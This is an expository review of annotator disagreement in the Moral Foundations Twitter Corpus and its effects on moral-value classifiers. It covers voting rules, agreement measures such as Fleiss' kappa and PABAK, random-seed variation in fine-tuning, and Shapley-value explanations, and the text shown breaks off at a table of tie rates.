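# Annotator disagreement on moral labels and the stability of classifiers and their explanations

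## Moral labels, text classifiers and explanations of their predictions

Moral-value classifiers are programs that assign moral categories, such as harm or fairness, to text. Social scientists use them to measure moral language in collections too large for people to read. For example, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) used one in *Less Is Moral* to study whose posts people endorsed on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled by hand, but annotators often disagree about which moral category, if any, a text expresses. Developers usually train on the label with the most votes. A close vote can therefore affect the classifier, its predictions, and the explanations that researchers compute for those predictions.

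### The five moral foundations

Most work in this area takes its categories from moral foundations theory, an account of moral judgement by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham. The theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations, each with a virtue that people approve of and a vice that they condemn. The example sentences below are invented.

| Foundation | Concern | Example | Label |
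|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting others from suffering | "They left an injured man lying in the road." | harm |
| Fairness/cheating | Equality, justice and rights | "People who do the same job should earn the same pay." | fairness |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Standing by one's own group | "He sold his teammates' plans to the other side." | betrayal |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for legitimate authority and tradition | "A soldier follows lawful orders, even ones he dislikes." | authority |
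| Purity/degradation | Keeping the body or sacred things free of contamination | "Nobody should bring filth like that into a church." | degradation |

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they concern how individuals should treat one another, and the other three the binding foundations, because they concern the cohesion of groups. A later extension of the theory added liberty/oppression. Fu and Rizoiu leave it out because the available datasets label it inconsistently and the main Twitter dataset lacks it.

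A text can carry several moral labels. For example, a tweet about praying for a sick friend may express both purity and care. A text that expresses a vice does not necessarily express the opposing virtue, since a tweet that condemns a beating may not mention kindness. Some researchers therefore use ten separate labels, while others merge each virtue and its vice into a single foundation.

### Labelling the Twitter corpus

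A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for study. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, published the one on which much of the research on moral disagreement relies. It holds 35,108 tweets on seven subjects: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests after the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set of tweets that another team had gathered for research on hate speech. (The counts that the paper lists for the seven subjects add up to 34,987, which is also the total that Fu and Rizoiu give.)

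Moral language is rare in ordinary tweets, so for each subject the team scored tweets by how close they were in meaning to lists of moral words. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten virtues and vices and added 500 with scores close to zero. The corpus therefore contains a higher proportion of moral language than Twitter does, and the proportion differs greatly by subject. After the vote, about 90% of the hate-speech tweets count as nonmoral, compared with about a fifth of the tweets on Hurricane Sandy.

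Undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions. The instructions tell annotators to decide first whether a tweet has moral content and, if it has none, to label it "nonmoral". Otherwise, they record the category that fits best, then any others that apply, and add a note if something about the tweet looks wrong. The instructions list anchor words for each category, such as "protect" and "compassion" for care, or "duty" and "law" for authority, but these words do not determine the label. Hoover and colleagues give the example of someone who threatens to murder a dog for being too cute, which mentions killing but is plainly a figure of speech.

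At least three people labelled each tweet independently. Together they are the tweet's annotator panel. Panel size varies by subject. Three people labelled every tweet about Hurricane Sandy, four labelled most of those about the election, and five labelled most of those about Black Lives Matter, while the #MeToo panels ranged from three to eight. Hoover and colleagues asked annotators to be consistent but discouraged them from giving up their own judgement to match the others, since in their view moral sentiment is subjective and forced agreement would hide its variety. Some of the disagreement in the corpus is therefore intentional.

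The number of annotators is uncertain. The 2020 paper reports 13, ten of whom described themselves as at least slightly liberal. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found 23 annotator identifiers in the released data. If each identifier stands for a different person, the published profile leaves out at least ten of them. Ren and colleagues count 128,418 annotations, or about 3.7 per tweet. They also found that the annotators fall into clusters whose members labelled many of the same tweets but shared few or none with other clusters. A panel is thus a small group drawn from one part of a small workforce, and nobody can compare all the annotators directly on the same texts.

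The corpus is still in use. Besides Ren and colleagues, Fu and Rizoiu trained and tested classifiers on it in 2026, and *Directed Social Regard* (2026) used the corpus's human labels to check an automatic measure of blame, aid and opposition in online text.

Fu and Rizoiu divide current moral classifiers into word lists, models trained further on labelled examples ("fine-tuned" models), and large language models given the question as a written prompt. They compared several by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On the Twitter corpus, the fine-tuned classifier Mformer scored 0.77, against 0.47 for a general model with 32 billion parameters that they prompted without fine-tuning. On short scenarios written by psychologists, the prompted model did better, scoring 0.79 against Mformer's 0.52. The prompted model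 was much weaker than the best models available in 2026, so the gap on Twitter may have narrowed since. Part of Mformer's lead on Twitter is also probably due to its training on labels from the same pool of annotators who labelled the test data.

### Fine-tuning and seeds

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one such model, *BERT*, on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, masked most of these, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, developers place a special marker before each text. The network computes a list of numbers C at the marker's position (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) that summarises the text. A new output layer, a table of weights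 W with one row per category, turns this summary into probabilities, p = softmax(CWᵀ), where the softmax function makes the results positive and makes them sum to one. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p for the recorded label, and adjusts all the network's weights, including the pretrained ones, to reduce it. Ren and colleagues train one such classifier per foundation, with the categories virtue, vice and absent, so the output layer has only about 2,300 weights in a network of 110 million. The network learns a good deal about the word "harm" in pretraining, but it learns how the annotators applied the categories only from the recorded labels.

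Training also involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. The computer generates a sequence of random-looking numbers from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. This sequence determines the initial weights of the output layer, the order of the training texts, and the effects of dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four general English tasks, changing only the seeds for the initial weights and the data order. The randomly initialised layer held 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. On a task with 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was about seven percentage points, partly because some runs failed and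 did little better than always guessing the most common answer. On a task with 67,000 examples, it was about 0.3 points. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation.

The Twitter corpus is between those two sizes, but its total size may be misleading because fewer than a thousand of its tweets have the voted label "purity". The variation on moral labels therefore needs to be measured separately.

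Two training runs can also reach the same accuracy and still differ on individual texts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two models that are each right 60% of the time but give the same answer on only 20% of the cases, a difference that comparing average scores cannot reveal. This is the lowest agreement possible, because two models with 60% accuracy must both be right on at least 20% of the cases.

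### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution is a score for each word that estimates how much the word contributed to a model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute one. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record the change in the output. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. Surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts close to the one being explained. Some researchers have also used the network's attention weights as attributions, but *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) cites a series of studies that found these weights unreliable for explaining predictions.

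The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a word's effect over all the combinations of other words that could accompany it. Let N be the set of words in the text, S a set of words that leaves out word i, and f(S) the model's output when only the words in S are present. A vertical bar on each side means "the number of words in". The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

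The first bracket is a weight, and the weights for each word sum to one. The second bracket is the change in output from adding word i to the words in S.

The table uses the two-word text "cruel joke" as an example. It gives made-up probabilities of the label "harm" from two classifiers trained in the same way with different seeds.

| Words present | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
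| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "cruel" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "joke" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| "cruel joke" | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With two words, each weight is 1/2. For the first classifier the calculation runs:

φ("cruel") = ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.625

φ("joke") = ½ × (0.05 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.125

The two values sum to 0.50, which is the difference between the output for the full text and the output for no words. Here "cruel" raises the predicted probability of harm and "joke" lowers it. The same calculation for the second classifier gives 0.30 for "cruel" and 0.20 for "joke", so both words raise the probability. The two classifiers therefore differ in how they use "joke", although both predict a 0.60 probability of harm for the full text.

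The scores also depend on the explanation method. Deleting one word at a time from the first classifier's input gives 0.55 for "cruel" and −0.20 for "joke". These differ from the Shapley values because deletion measures each word's effect only when all the other words are present.

Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute, since a text of just 20 words requires the model's output for more than a million subsets. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP, a widely used family of methods, instead samples some of the subsets and fills in the missing inputs with values drawn from background data. A second run can draw different samples and return different scores for the same model and input. In one of their examples, changing only the explainer's settings produced two lists of the three most important factors in a loan decision, with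 no factor in common. Their data are tables of personal and financial attributes, so the results do not show how large the effect is on text, although the sampling that causes it is the same wherever these approximations are used.

### Rationales, plausibility and faithfulness

People can also explain a label by highlighting the words that are their reason for it, called a rationale. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, asked for the smallest stretch of text that justified each moral label in a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments. The instructions for the Twitter corpus called only for labels and notes, so a study that needs human rationales for those tweets has to collect them separately.

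Rationales let researchers check whether an attribution resembles the reasons people give, a property called plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because it is convincing but wrong.

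Suppose a classifier has learned to output "fairness" whenever a tweet contains a certain hashtag. If a tweet contains both the hashtag and the word "unjust", an explanation that highlights "unjust" would look right to most readers but would be false. Readers might reject the faithful explanation, which highlights the hashtag, as absurd. DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with human rationales cannot establish that the model relied on the highlighted words.

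Disagreement among people affects plausibility and faithfulness differently. Researchers judge plausibility against a human reference, which depends on who supplied it. Vargas and colleagues, for example, had two annotators for the moral labels and took the first one's rationales as correct. Faithfulness doesn't require such a reference, but researchers have to estimate it with indirect tests because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Sun notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

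### Where a small change can enter

Between a tweet and the score of an explanation there are five steps at which a small change can alter the result:

1. The panel: a different three or four people from the same pool might have chosen other labels.
2. The vote: when a panel is nearly split, one person's choice can decide which label the classifier learns from.
3. The training run: a new seed can produce a classifier with the same accuracy that treats individual words differently.
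4. The explanation method: two methods can disagree about one prediction, and a method that samples can disagree with itself when someone runs it again.
5. The scoring: the result depends on whose rationale serves as the reference and on which test of faithfulness the researcher picks.

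## Why people disagree about harm, fairness and other moral categories

Two people who read the same tweet can give it different moral labels for several reasons. The tweet may express more than one value, and each person may record a different one. The wording may be ambiguous, or one annotator may make a mistake. The two may hold different moral or political views, or one of them might have answered differently on another day. A developer would want to correct a mistake, but a social scientist may want to study a difference in moral views. The Twitter corpus contains the labels but not the reasons for them, so researchers have to infer why annotators disagreed.

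### Three tweets about the Baltimore protests

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples of tweets on which the annotators disagreed strongly. All three concern the protests over Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in police custody.

One tweet reports that Gray needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, that he was unarmed and that he died that day. Annotators gave harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral two votes each, and authority and subversion one each. Most of these labels are easy to defend. A fatal beating is harm. Violence against an unarmed man is unjust, which fits cheating, and it betrays people whom the police ought to protect. Even "nonmoral" is defensible, because the tweet lists facts without stating a judgement.

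Much of this disagreement comes from how the corpus records labels. An annotator who enters only "harm" has in effect answered "no" to cheating, even if they noticed the injustice and thought it secondary. In some of their work, Hoover and colleagues also asked annotators to identify the main moral concern in a text. The annotators agreed far less about that than about whether a particular concern was present.

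Another tweet reads "no justice, no peace." Its labels include degradation and nonmoral, both of which Mokhberian and colleagues consider unrelated to the text. Degradation does look like a mistake, and a single wrong letter could have caused it, because the corpus instructions use the codes FN for cheating and PN for degradation. "Nonmoral" is less clearly wrong. The instructions list "justice" as an anchor word for fairness, but an annotator could have read the phrase as a familiar chant with little meaning by itself. Calling that label an error is also a judgement about the tweet, and the original annotator might disagree.

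In the remaining tweet, the writer is delighted that six officers have been arrested, is sickened to think how scared Gray was, and asks who the thugs are now. Mokhberian and colleagues think the tweet's labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. Someone who thinks the arrests were overdue may see a demand for fairness, while someone who sympathises with the officers may see an attack on authority.

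The annotators' politics could affect the labels, and of the 13 annotators whom Hoover and colleagues describe, ten were liberal, one was moderate and two were conservative. A panel of three drawn at random from those 13 would have no conservative member 58% of the time. The real panels were not random, so the true share of panels without a conservative could be higher or lower.

### Ambiguous texts

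Hoover and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which foundation an expression belongs to from uncertainty about what its author meant. Their example of the second is a message that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The message is clearly moral, but the right category depends on who wrote it. A secular liberal would probably be writing about women's rights, which would make it a matter of fairness and cheating, while a conservative Christian would probably be condemning abortion itself, which suggests degradation. The annotators usually had no information about the author.

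The team trained annotators to rely on the explicit wording and to guess at the author's intention only when they could strongly justify the guess. This rule limits speculation, but it doesn't produce a label for the abortion message, which, read literally, is moral but fits no foundation. The Twitter corpus has no category for such a text. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, a later collection of about 16,000 comments, added one called "thin morality".

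Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models in the annotation*, estimated how much of the disagreement can be predicted from the text alone. For each text and category, they calculated the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the panel splits evenly. They averaged each text's entropy over the categories and fitted a regression to predict that average from properties of the text, such as its length, readability, emotional tone and use of irony.

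These properties explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement on the Twitter corpus and about 10% on the Reddit corpus, which had less disagreement overall. Complexity was the strongest predictor in both and accounted for more than half of the explained variation on Twitter. Irony was associated with more disagreement. Texts that told a story had less, perhaps because a story makes it clearer who did what to whom. Names of people and places were associated with less disagreement on Twitter but more on Reddit.

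The annotators' values do not necessarily account for all of the other 82% on Twitter. Falk and Lapesa detected irony and storytelling with automatic tools, which make mistakes. The entropy is also a rough measure with panels of three or four, since another panel could have split differently over the same tweet. No property of the text could predict that part of the variation.

Falk and Lapesa suggest several reasons why the properties of the text explain more of the variation on Twitter than on Reddit: tweets provide less context, the Reddit corpus had fewer annotators (five), and "thin morality" gave those annotators a label for weak cases. The two corpora differ in all of these respects, so comparing them cannot separate their effects. The definitions of the foundations are a less likely cause. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which introduced the Mformer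 classifier, compared the definitions given to annotators of the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and a corpus of news articles, and found them consistent.

### Differences between annotators

*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling" (the public withdrawal of support from someone accused of wrongdoing), examines the annotators as well as the texts. Its annotators agreed moderately about the stance a text took (0.501 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They agreed much less about whether the text was acceptable (0.222), which suggests that people can understand a text in much the same way and still judge it differently.

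The researchers also scored the annotators on the five moral foundations and grouped those with similar profiles. Group membership correlated with the scores for the three binding foundations: loyalty (0.60), authority (0.76) and purity (0.79). The researchers found no significant relationship between the annotators' moral scores and their other recorded traits. A panel balanced by gender, for example, may therefore still be unbalanced in its moral views.

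Annotators of the Twitter corpus have consistent leanings too. Ren and colleagues, whose classifier learns a separate adjustment for each annotator, describe two people who worked on similar tweets. Both tended to choose harm and avoid care, but one often left out the fairness foundation while the other often marked its virtue. They therefore differ on a particular foundation, not simply in how readily they apply moral labels. This difference could reflect their moral views or their habits in applying the instructions. Ren and colleagues could not check which, because they lacked the annotators' political and psychological data.

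The evidence that more training reduces disagreement is weak. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* presents six studies of people coding moral content. Features of the text and characteristics of the coders both predicted how reliable the coding was, while the amount of detail in the training made little difference. Agreement reached an acceptable level when the researchers simplified the training and had coders treat moral judgements as quick intuitions.

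### Why the corpus team did not maximise agreement

Hoover and colleagues' annotators discussed their disagreements early in the project and sometimes changed a label afterwards. More discussion could have increased agreement, but the team limited it because, in its view, no objective standard exists for checking a moral label. The nearest substitute is consensus within some group of people. If trained annotators don't agree about a tweet, the link between the tweet and the moral foundation may be weak, may hold only in some contexts, or may not exist.

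The argument is sound for the tweet about the six officers, because a unanimous label would misrepresent how people read it. It is less convincing for "no justice, no peace", because discussion might have exposed a wrong label. The team encouraged annotators to trust their own judgement, which preserved real differences in moral perception but also some carelessness, and readers cannot tell the two apart from the published labels.

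### Fleiss' kappa, PABAK and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. This measure is misleading for rare labels. If two people each mark harm on a few tweets in a hundred, they will agree on most tweets even if they choose them at random.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Let P̄ be the observed agreement, meaning the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all texts. Let P̄ₑ be the agreement to expect by chance, which is the sum of the squared overall shares of each answer. Then

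κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For a panel of three, *NepEMO* (2025), a study of emotion labels on Nepali Reddit posts, gives the agreement on text i as

Pᵢ = (Σ nᵢⱼ² − 3) / 6

where nᵢⱼ is the number of annotators who gave answer j. A unanimous panel scores (9 − 3)/6 = 1. A panel split two to one scores (4 + 1 − 3)/6 = 1/3, because only one of its three pairs agrees.

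Suppose two annotators label 100 tweets for harm, with these invented results:

| | Second annotator: harm | Second annotator: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harm | 4 | 4 |
| First annotator: no harm | 4 | 88 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 tweets, so P̄ = 0.92. Of their 200 answers, 16 were "harm", a share of 0.08. Chance agreement is therefore 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

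The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, replaces the estimate of chance agreement with the value it would have if both answers were equally common. For a yes-or-no label that value is one half, and the formula reduces to

PABAK = 2P̄ − 1

In the example, PABAK is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. On many conventional scales, a kappa of 0.46 counts as moderate and 0.84 as almost perfect, although both values come from the same 100 tweets.

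A kappa of 0.46, reported alone, doesn't show that the annotators gave the same answer 92% of the time. PABAK is 0.84 even though they agreed little about harm, with both marking it on only four of the 12 tweets that at least one of them marked. If each had instead marked harm on four tweets that the other passed over, and neither had marked the other 92, agreement would still be 92% and PABAK would still be 0.84, but kappa would fall to −0.04. Kappa is more informative than PABAK for a developer who wants a classifier to find harm.

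Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives the formula as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha can handle missing answers, which is useful when each annotator has labelled only some of the texts. It can also treat some disagreements as larger than others, for example on a rating scale. For a simple yes-or-no label and complete panels it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, and for the 100 tweets in the table it is also 0.46.

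### Agreement in the Twitter corpus

Hoover and colleagues published kappa and PABAK for each label and subject. Their column for the whole corpus matches the Hurricane Sandy column in every row, almost certainly because of a copying error. It is impossible to tell which column is correct, so the table below omits both. Its last column is a simple average of the other six.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Baltimore | Black Lives Matter | Election | Hate speech | #MeToo | Average kappa |
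|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Harm | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Cheating | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Authority | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
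| Subversion | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Degradation | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Most of these values are low. Harm ranges from 0.18 on the Baltimore tweets to 0.39 on the Black Lives Matter tweets, and fairness from 0.03 on the hate-speech tweets to 0.53 on the Black Lives Matter tweets. By comparison, the three annotators of *NepEMO* reached kappas between 0.87 and 0.94 for emotion and sentiment, but they had different instructions and texts.

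Kappa and PABAK can be used together to estimate how likely a second annotator is to give a tweet a label once one annotator has done so. PABAK gives the observed agreement, and kappa then gives p, the overall share of "yes" answers. The probability is p + κ(1 − p). For harm, it is about 24% on the Baltimore tweets and 51% on the Black Lives Matter tweets. For fairness, it is about 59% on the Black Lives Matter tweets and only 4 or 5% on the hate-speech tweets. These estimates are rough because panel sizes vary and the published coefficients have only two decimal places.

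Annotators also disagreed about whether a tweet had any moral content, which is the first decision in the instructions. Kappa for the "nonmoral" label was 0.57 on the Baltimore tweets but 0.02 on the All Lives Matter tweets, where two annotators gave the same answer only about 58% of the time.

Hoover and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of moral content and consider agreement reasonably high once they adjust for it. The adjusted values (PABAK) are higher mostly because annotators agree that a rare label is absent. The highest PABAK among the six subjects is 0.98, for purity in the hate-speech tweets. Only six of those roughly 5,000 tweets have purity as a voted label, and annotators hardly agreed on which tweets contained it (kappa 0.10).

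One annotator with an unusual understanding of authority could explain most of the disagreement about that category in the hate-speech tweets, where the published kappa is −0.10 and PABAK is 0.57. If one member of a three-person panel marked authority on a third of the tweets and the other two never did, kappa would be about −0.13 and PABAK 0.56. This explanation also fits the small number of tweets, 29, that have authority as a voted label. Other patterns could produce similar figures.

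The subject of the tweets appears to affect agreement at least as much as the moral category does. The Black Lives Matter tweets have the highest kappa for eight of the ten labels and tie for the highest on purity. Kappa also differed greatly by topic in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a set of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. It was high for about half of the topics, perhaps because these were explicitly moral, and lower for the rest.

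In the Twitter data, however, different clusters of annotators labeled different tweets, so differences between topics may partly be differences between annotators. The higher agreement on the Black Lives Matter tweets may reflect more like-minded annotators, clearer moral language, or both. To find out, the same annotators would have to label tweets on several topics.

### Whether harm and fairness are especially hard to label

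In the Twitter corpus, annotators agreed more about care, harm, fairness, cheating and loyalty than about betrayal, authority, subversion, purity and degradation. The average kappas in the table are between 0.28 and 0.32 for the first group and between 0.19 and 0.21 for the second. The corpus therefore gives no evidence that harm and fairness are especially difficult categories, even though political arguments are often about who suffered and who was treated unjustly.

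Ren and colleagues found a similar order when they computed Krippendorff's alpha for whole foundations, with virtue, vice and absent as the possible answers. Agreement was low to moderate for every foundation, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Betrayal probably lowers agreement on loyalty, since annotators agree on the virtue label alone about as much as they do on harm and fairness. Mokhberian and colleagues add that annotators were unanimous on few of the tweets whose voted label was purity or degradation.

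Rarity may explain part of the gap. According to Ren and colleagues, annotators marked care or harm in about 20% of annotations, fairness or cheating in 19%, authority or subversion in 14%, loyalty or betrayal in 14%, and purity or degradation in 9%. If annotators make occasional mistakes at the same rate for every label, kappa and alpha will be lower for the rarer ones. But rarity cannot explain the whole gap, because harm is the voted label of only about 4% of the hate-speech tweets, compared with 17% of the All Lives Matter tweets, yet its kappa is higher on the hate-speech tweets (0.37 versus 0.20).

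The annotators' own values may also contribute to disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 5, the 13 annotators whom Hoover and colleagues describe rated the importance of care at 3.67 on average and fairness at 3.55, but authority at 1.96, loyalty at 1.86 and purity at 1.46. People who attach little weight to purity may be less practised at recognising it. More conservative annotators might agree better about authority, loyalty and purity, but the corpus cannot show this.

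The order is different in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which concerns moral judgements in English and Chinese. Pairs of human annotators agreed most about care and harm, with a kappa of 0.90. Authority came next at 0.66, although annotators agree poorly about it in tweets. The study divides fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Proportionality had a kappa of 0.64, while equality was among the three lowest categories, with loyalty and purity. A single score for "fairness" may therefore combine a concept that people recognise fairly reliably with one that they do not.

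Fairness seems even harder to label in images. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) used a classifier to give photographs moral labels and asked people to check them. Agreement was highest for care and lowest for fairness, at 0.184. This may be because a photograph can show an injury directly but seldom shows what someone deserved or which rule applied.

Vargas and colleagues' corpus of Brazilian Instagram comments adds little to this comparison. Only two people assigned its moral labels, so any agreement coefficient describes just that pair. Across the other sources, care and harm are usually among the easier categories and purity among the harder ones. Where fairness ranks depends on the material and on how the researchers define it.

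### Annotators who disagree with themselves

All the coefficients above compare different people. To find out whether annotators are consistent with themselves, researchers have to show them the same text again once they have had time to forget their first answer. The agreement between an annotator's two answers is called intra-annotator agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed research on language data and found that few teams report it. In their own experiments on four labelling tasks, annotators changed their answers about 25% of the time.

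This kind of inconsistency limits how often two people can agree. Suppose two annotators have the same moral views, and each would mark a borderline tweet as harm 80% of the time. An annotator who sees the tweet twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The two annotators agree with each other with the same probability, so they disagree about such tweets 32% of the time. More generally, if answers on different occasions are independent, two annotators cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average.

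Hoover and colleagues report agreement only between annotators. Some of the disagreement in the Twitter corpus must come from people who would have answered differently on another day, but how much is unknown. The 25% figure comes from other tasks, and moral labels could be more stable or less.

### Separating errors from legitimate variation

Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers but not which one was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a method for identifying mistakes and tested it on natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

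In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote an explanation for each label they chose, producing 1,933 explanations. In the second round, each annotator saw the labels and explanations for a pair, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense as a reason for its label, producing 7,732 judgements. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it, and as legitimate variation if they still accepted at least one, even when nobody else had chosen that label.

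If the method were applied to the Baltimore tweets, whoever labelled "no justice, no peace" as degradation would be asked to explain the choice. Someone who had entered the wrong code would notice the mistake at once. An annotator who saw betrayal in the tweet about Gray's spinal surgery could explain that the police had failed people they were supposed to protect, and the label would be kept.

The method depends on annotators being willing to reconsider. Some may defend a careless answer, and others may abandon a reasonable minority view after reading what the rest of the panel wrote. Moral questions could make both problems worse, because people often have more at stake in a moral judgement than in deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

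The method also takes a lot of work. The Twitter corpus has about 128,000 annotations, and if every panel member judged every annotation on their tweets, the second round alone would require nearly half a million judgements. The original annotators were students who finished the work before 2020 and wrote no explanations, so a team using the method would probably need new annotators to relabel a sample of the tweets.

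## How majority voting produces labels that a single annotator can change

Researchers who use the Twitter corpus cannot ask the original annotators what they meant, so most researchers settle disagreements by vote. They have to decide how many votes a label needs and what to do with a tweet when no label gets enough. Teams have made these decisions differently for the same tweets.

### Voting rules

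Hoover and colleagues count the votes for each label separately, so a tweet can have several labels. A tweet keeps every label that at least 50% of its annotators chose, which means two votes out of four are enough. The team chose this rule because it is familiar and simple, and recommended that other researchers try more sensitive methods.

On some tweets, no label is chosen by at least 50% of the annotators. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) and *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) both count these tweets as nonmoral, and the second paper attributes the practice to the corpus team. The nonmoral label therefore covers both tweets in which no annotator saw moral content and tweets in which three annotators each saw a different moral value.

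Mokhberian and colleagues give each tweet a single label, the one with the most votes, and break ties at random. Other researchers accept any label that at least one annotator chose. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) lists Mformer's developers among them.

The tweet about Freddie Gray's spinal surgery shows how much the rule matters. It received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral, and one each for authority and subversion. The panel probably had four or five members, since two people chose nonmoral and another two chose harm, and no Baltimore panel had more than five.

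| Rule | Result with a panel of four | Result with a panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every label with at least 50% of the panel | harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral | no label |
| The same, with "nonmoral" when no label reaches 50% | harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral | nonmoral |
| The label with the most votes, chosen at random in a tie | harm, cheating, betrayal or nonmoral | harm, cheating, betrayal or nonmoral |
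| Every moral label with at least one vote | harm, cheating, betrayal, authority and subversion | harm, cheating, betrayal, authority and subversion |

With four annotators, the 50% rule labels the tweet both moral and nonmoral. With five, the fallback labels it nonmoral, although three of the five saw something moral in it. Under random tie-breaking, the label could change from harm to nonmoral the next time someone prepares the data, even if the annotations stay the same.

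The fallback probably affects many tweets. Nearly all of the All Lives Matter tweets had three annotators each, and the published agreement figures imply that annotators chose "nonmoral" about 31% of the time, almost independently of one another. At that rate, about 23% of the tweets would get two or more "nonmoral" votes, but Hoover and colleagues count 39% as nonmoral. On most of the roughly 700 tweets that make up the difference, at least two of the three annotators probably saw moral content but disagreed about which kind.

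The counts for Hurricane Sandy are less reliable. Hoover and colleagues list 895 of those tweets as nonmoral, or about a fifth, but several numbers in that column of their table appear to be one row out of place. Liscio and colleagues later counted 1,313, or about 29%, which is probably more accurate.

### Labels that depend on one vote

An exact tie is possible only when the panel has an even number of members. Hoover and colleagues report how many of the moral labels that such panels produced were ties:

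| Subject | Voted moral labels from even-sized panels | Share that were exact ties |
|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 162 | 52.2% |
| Baltimore | 311 | 70.1% |
| Black Lives Matter | 349 | 53.6% |
| Election | 2,979 | 60.7% |
| #MeToo | 2,533 | 62.7% |

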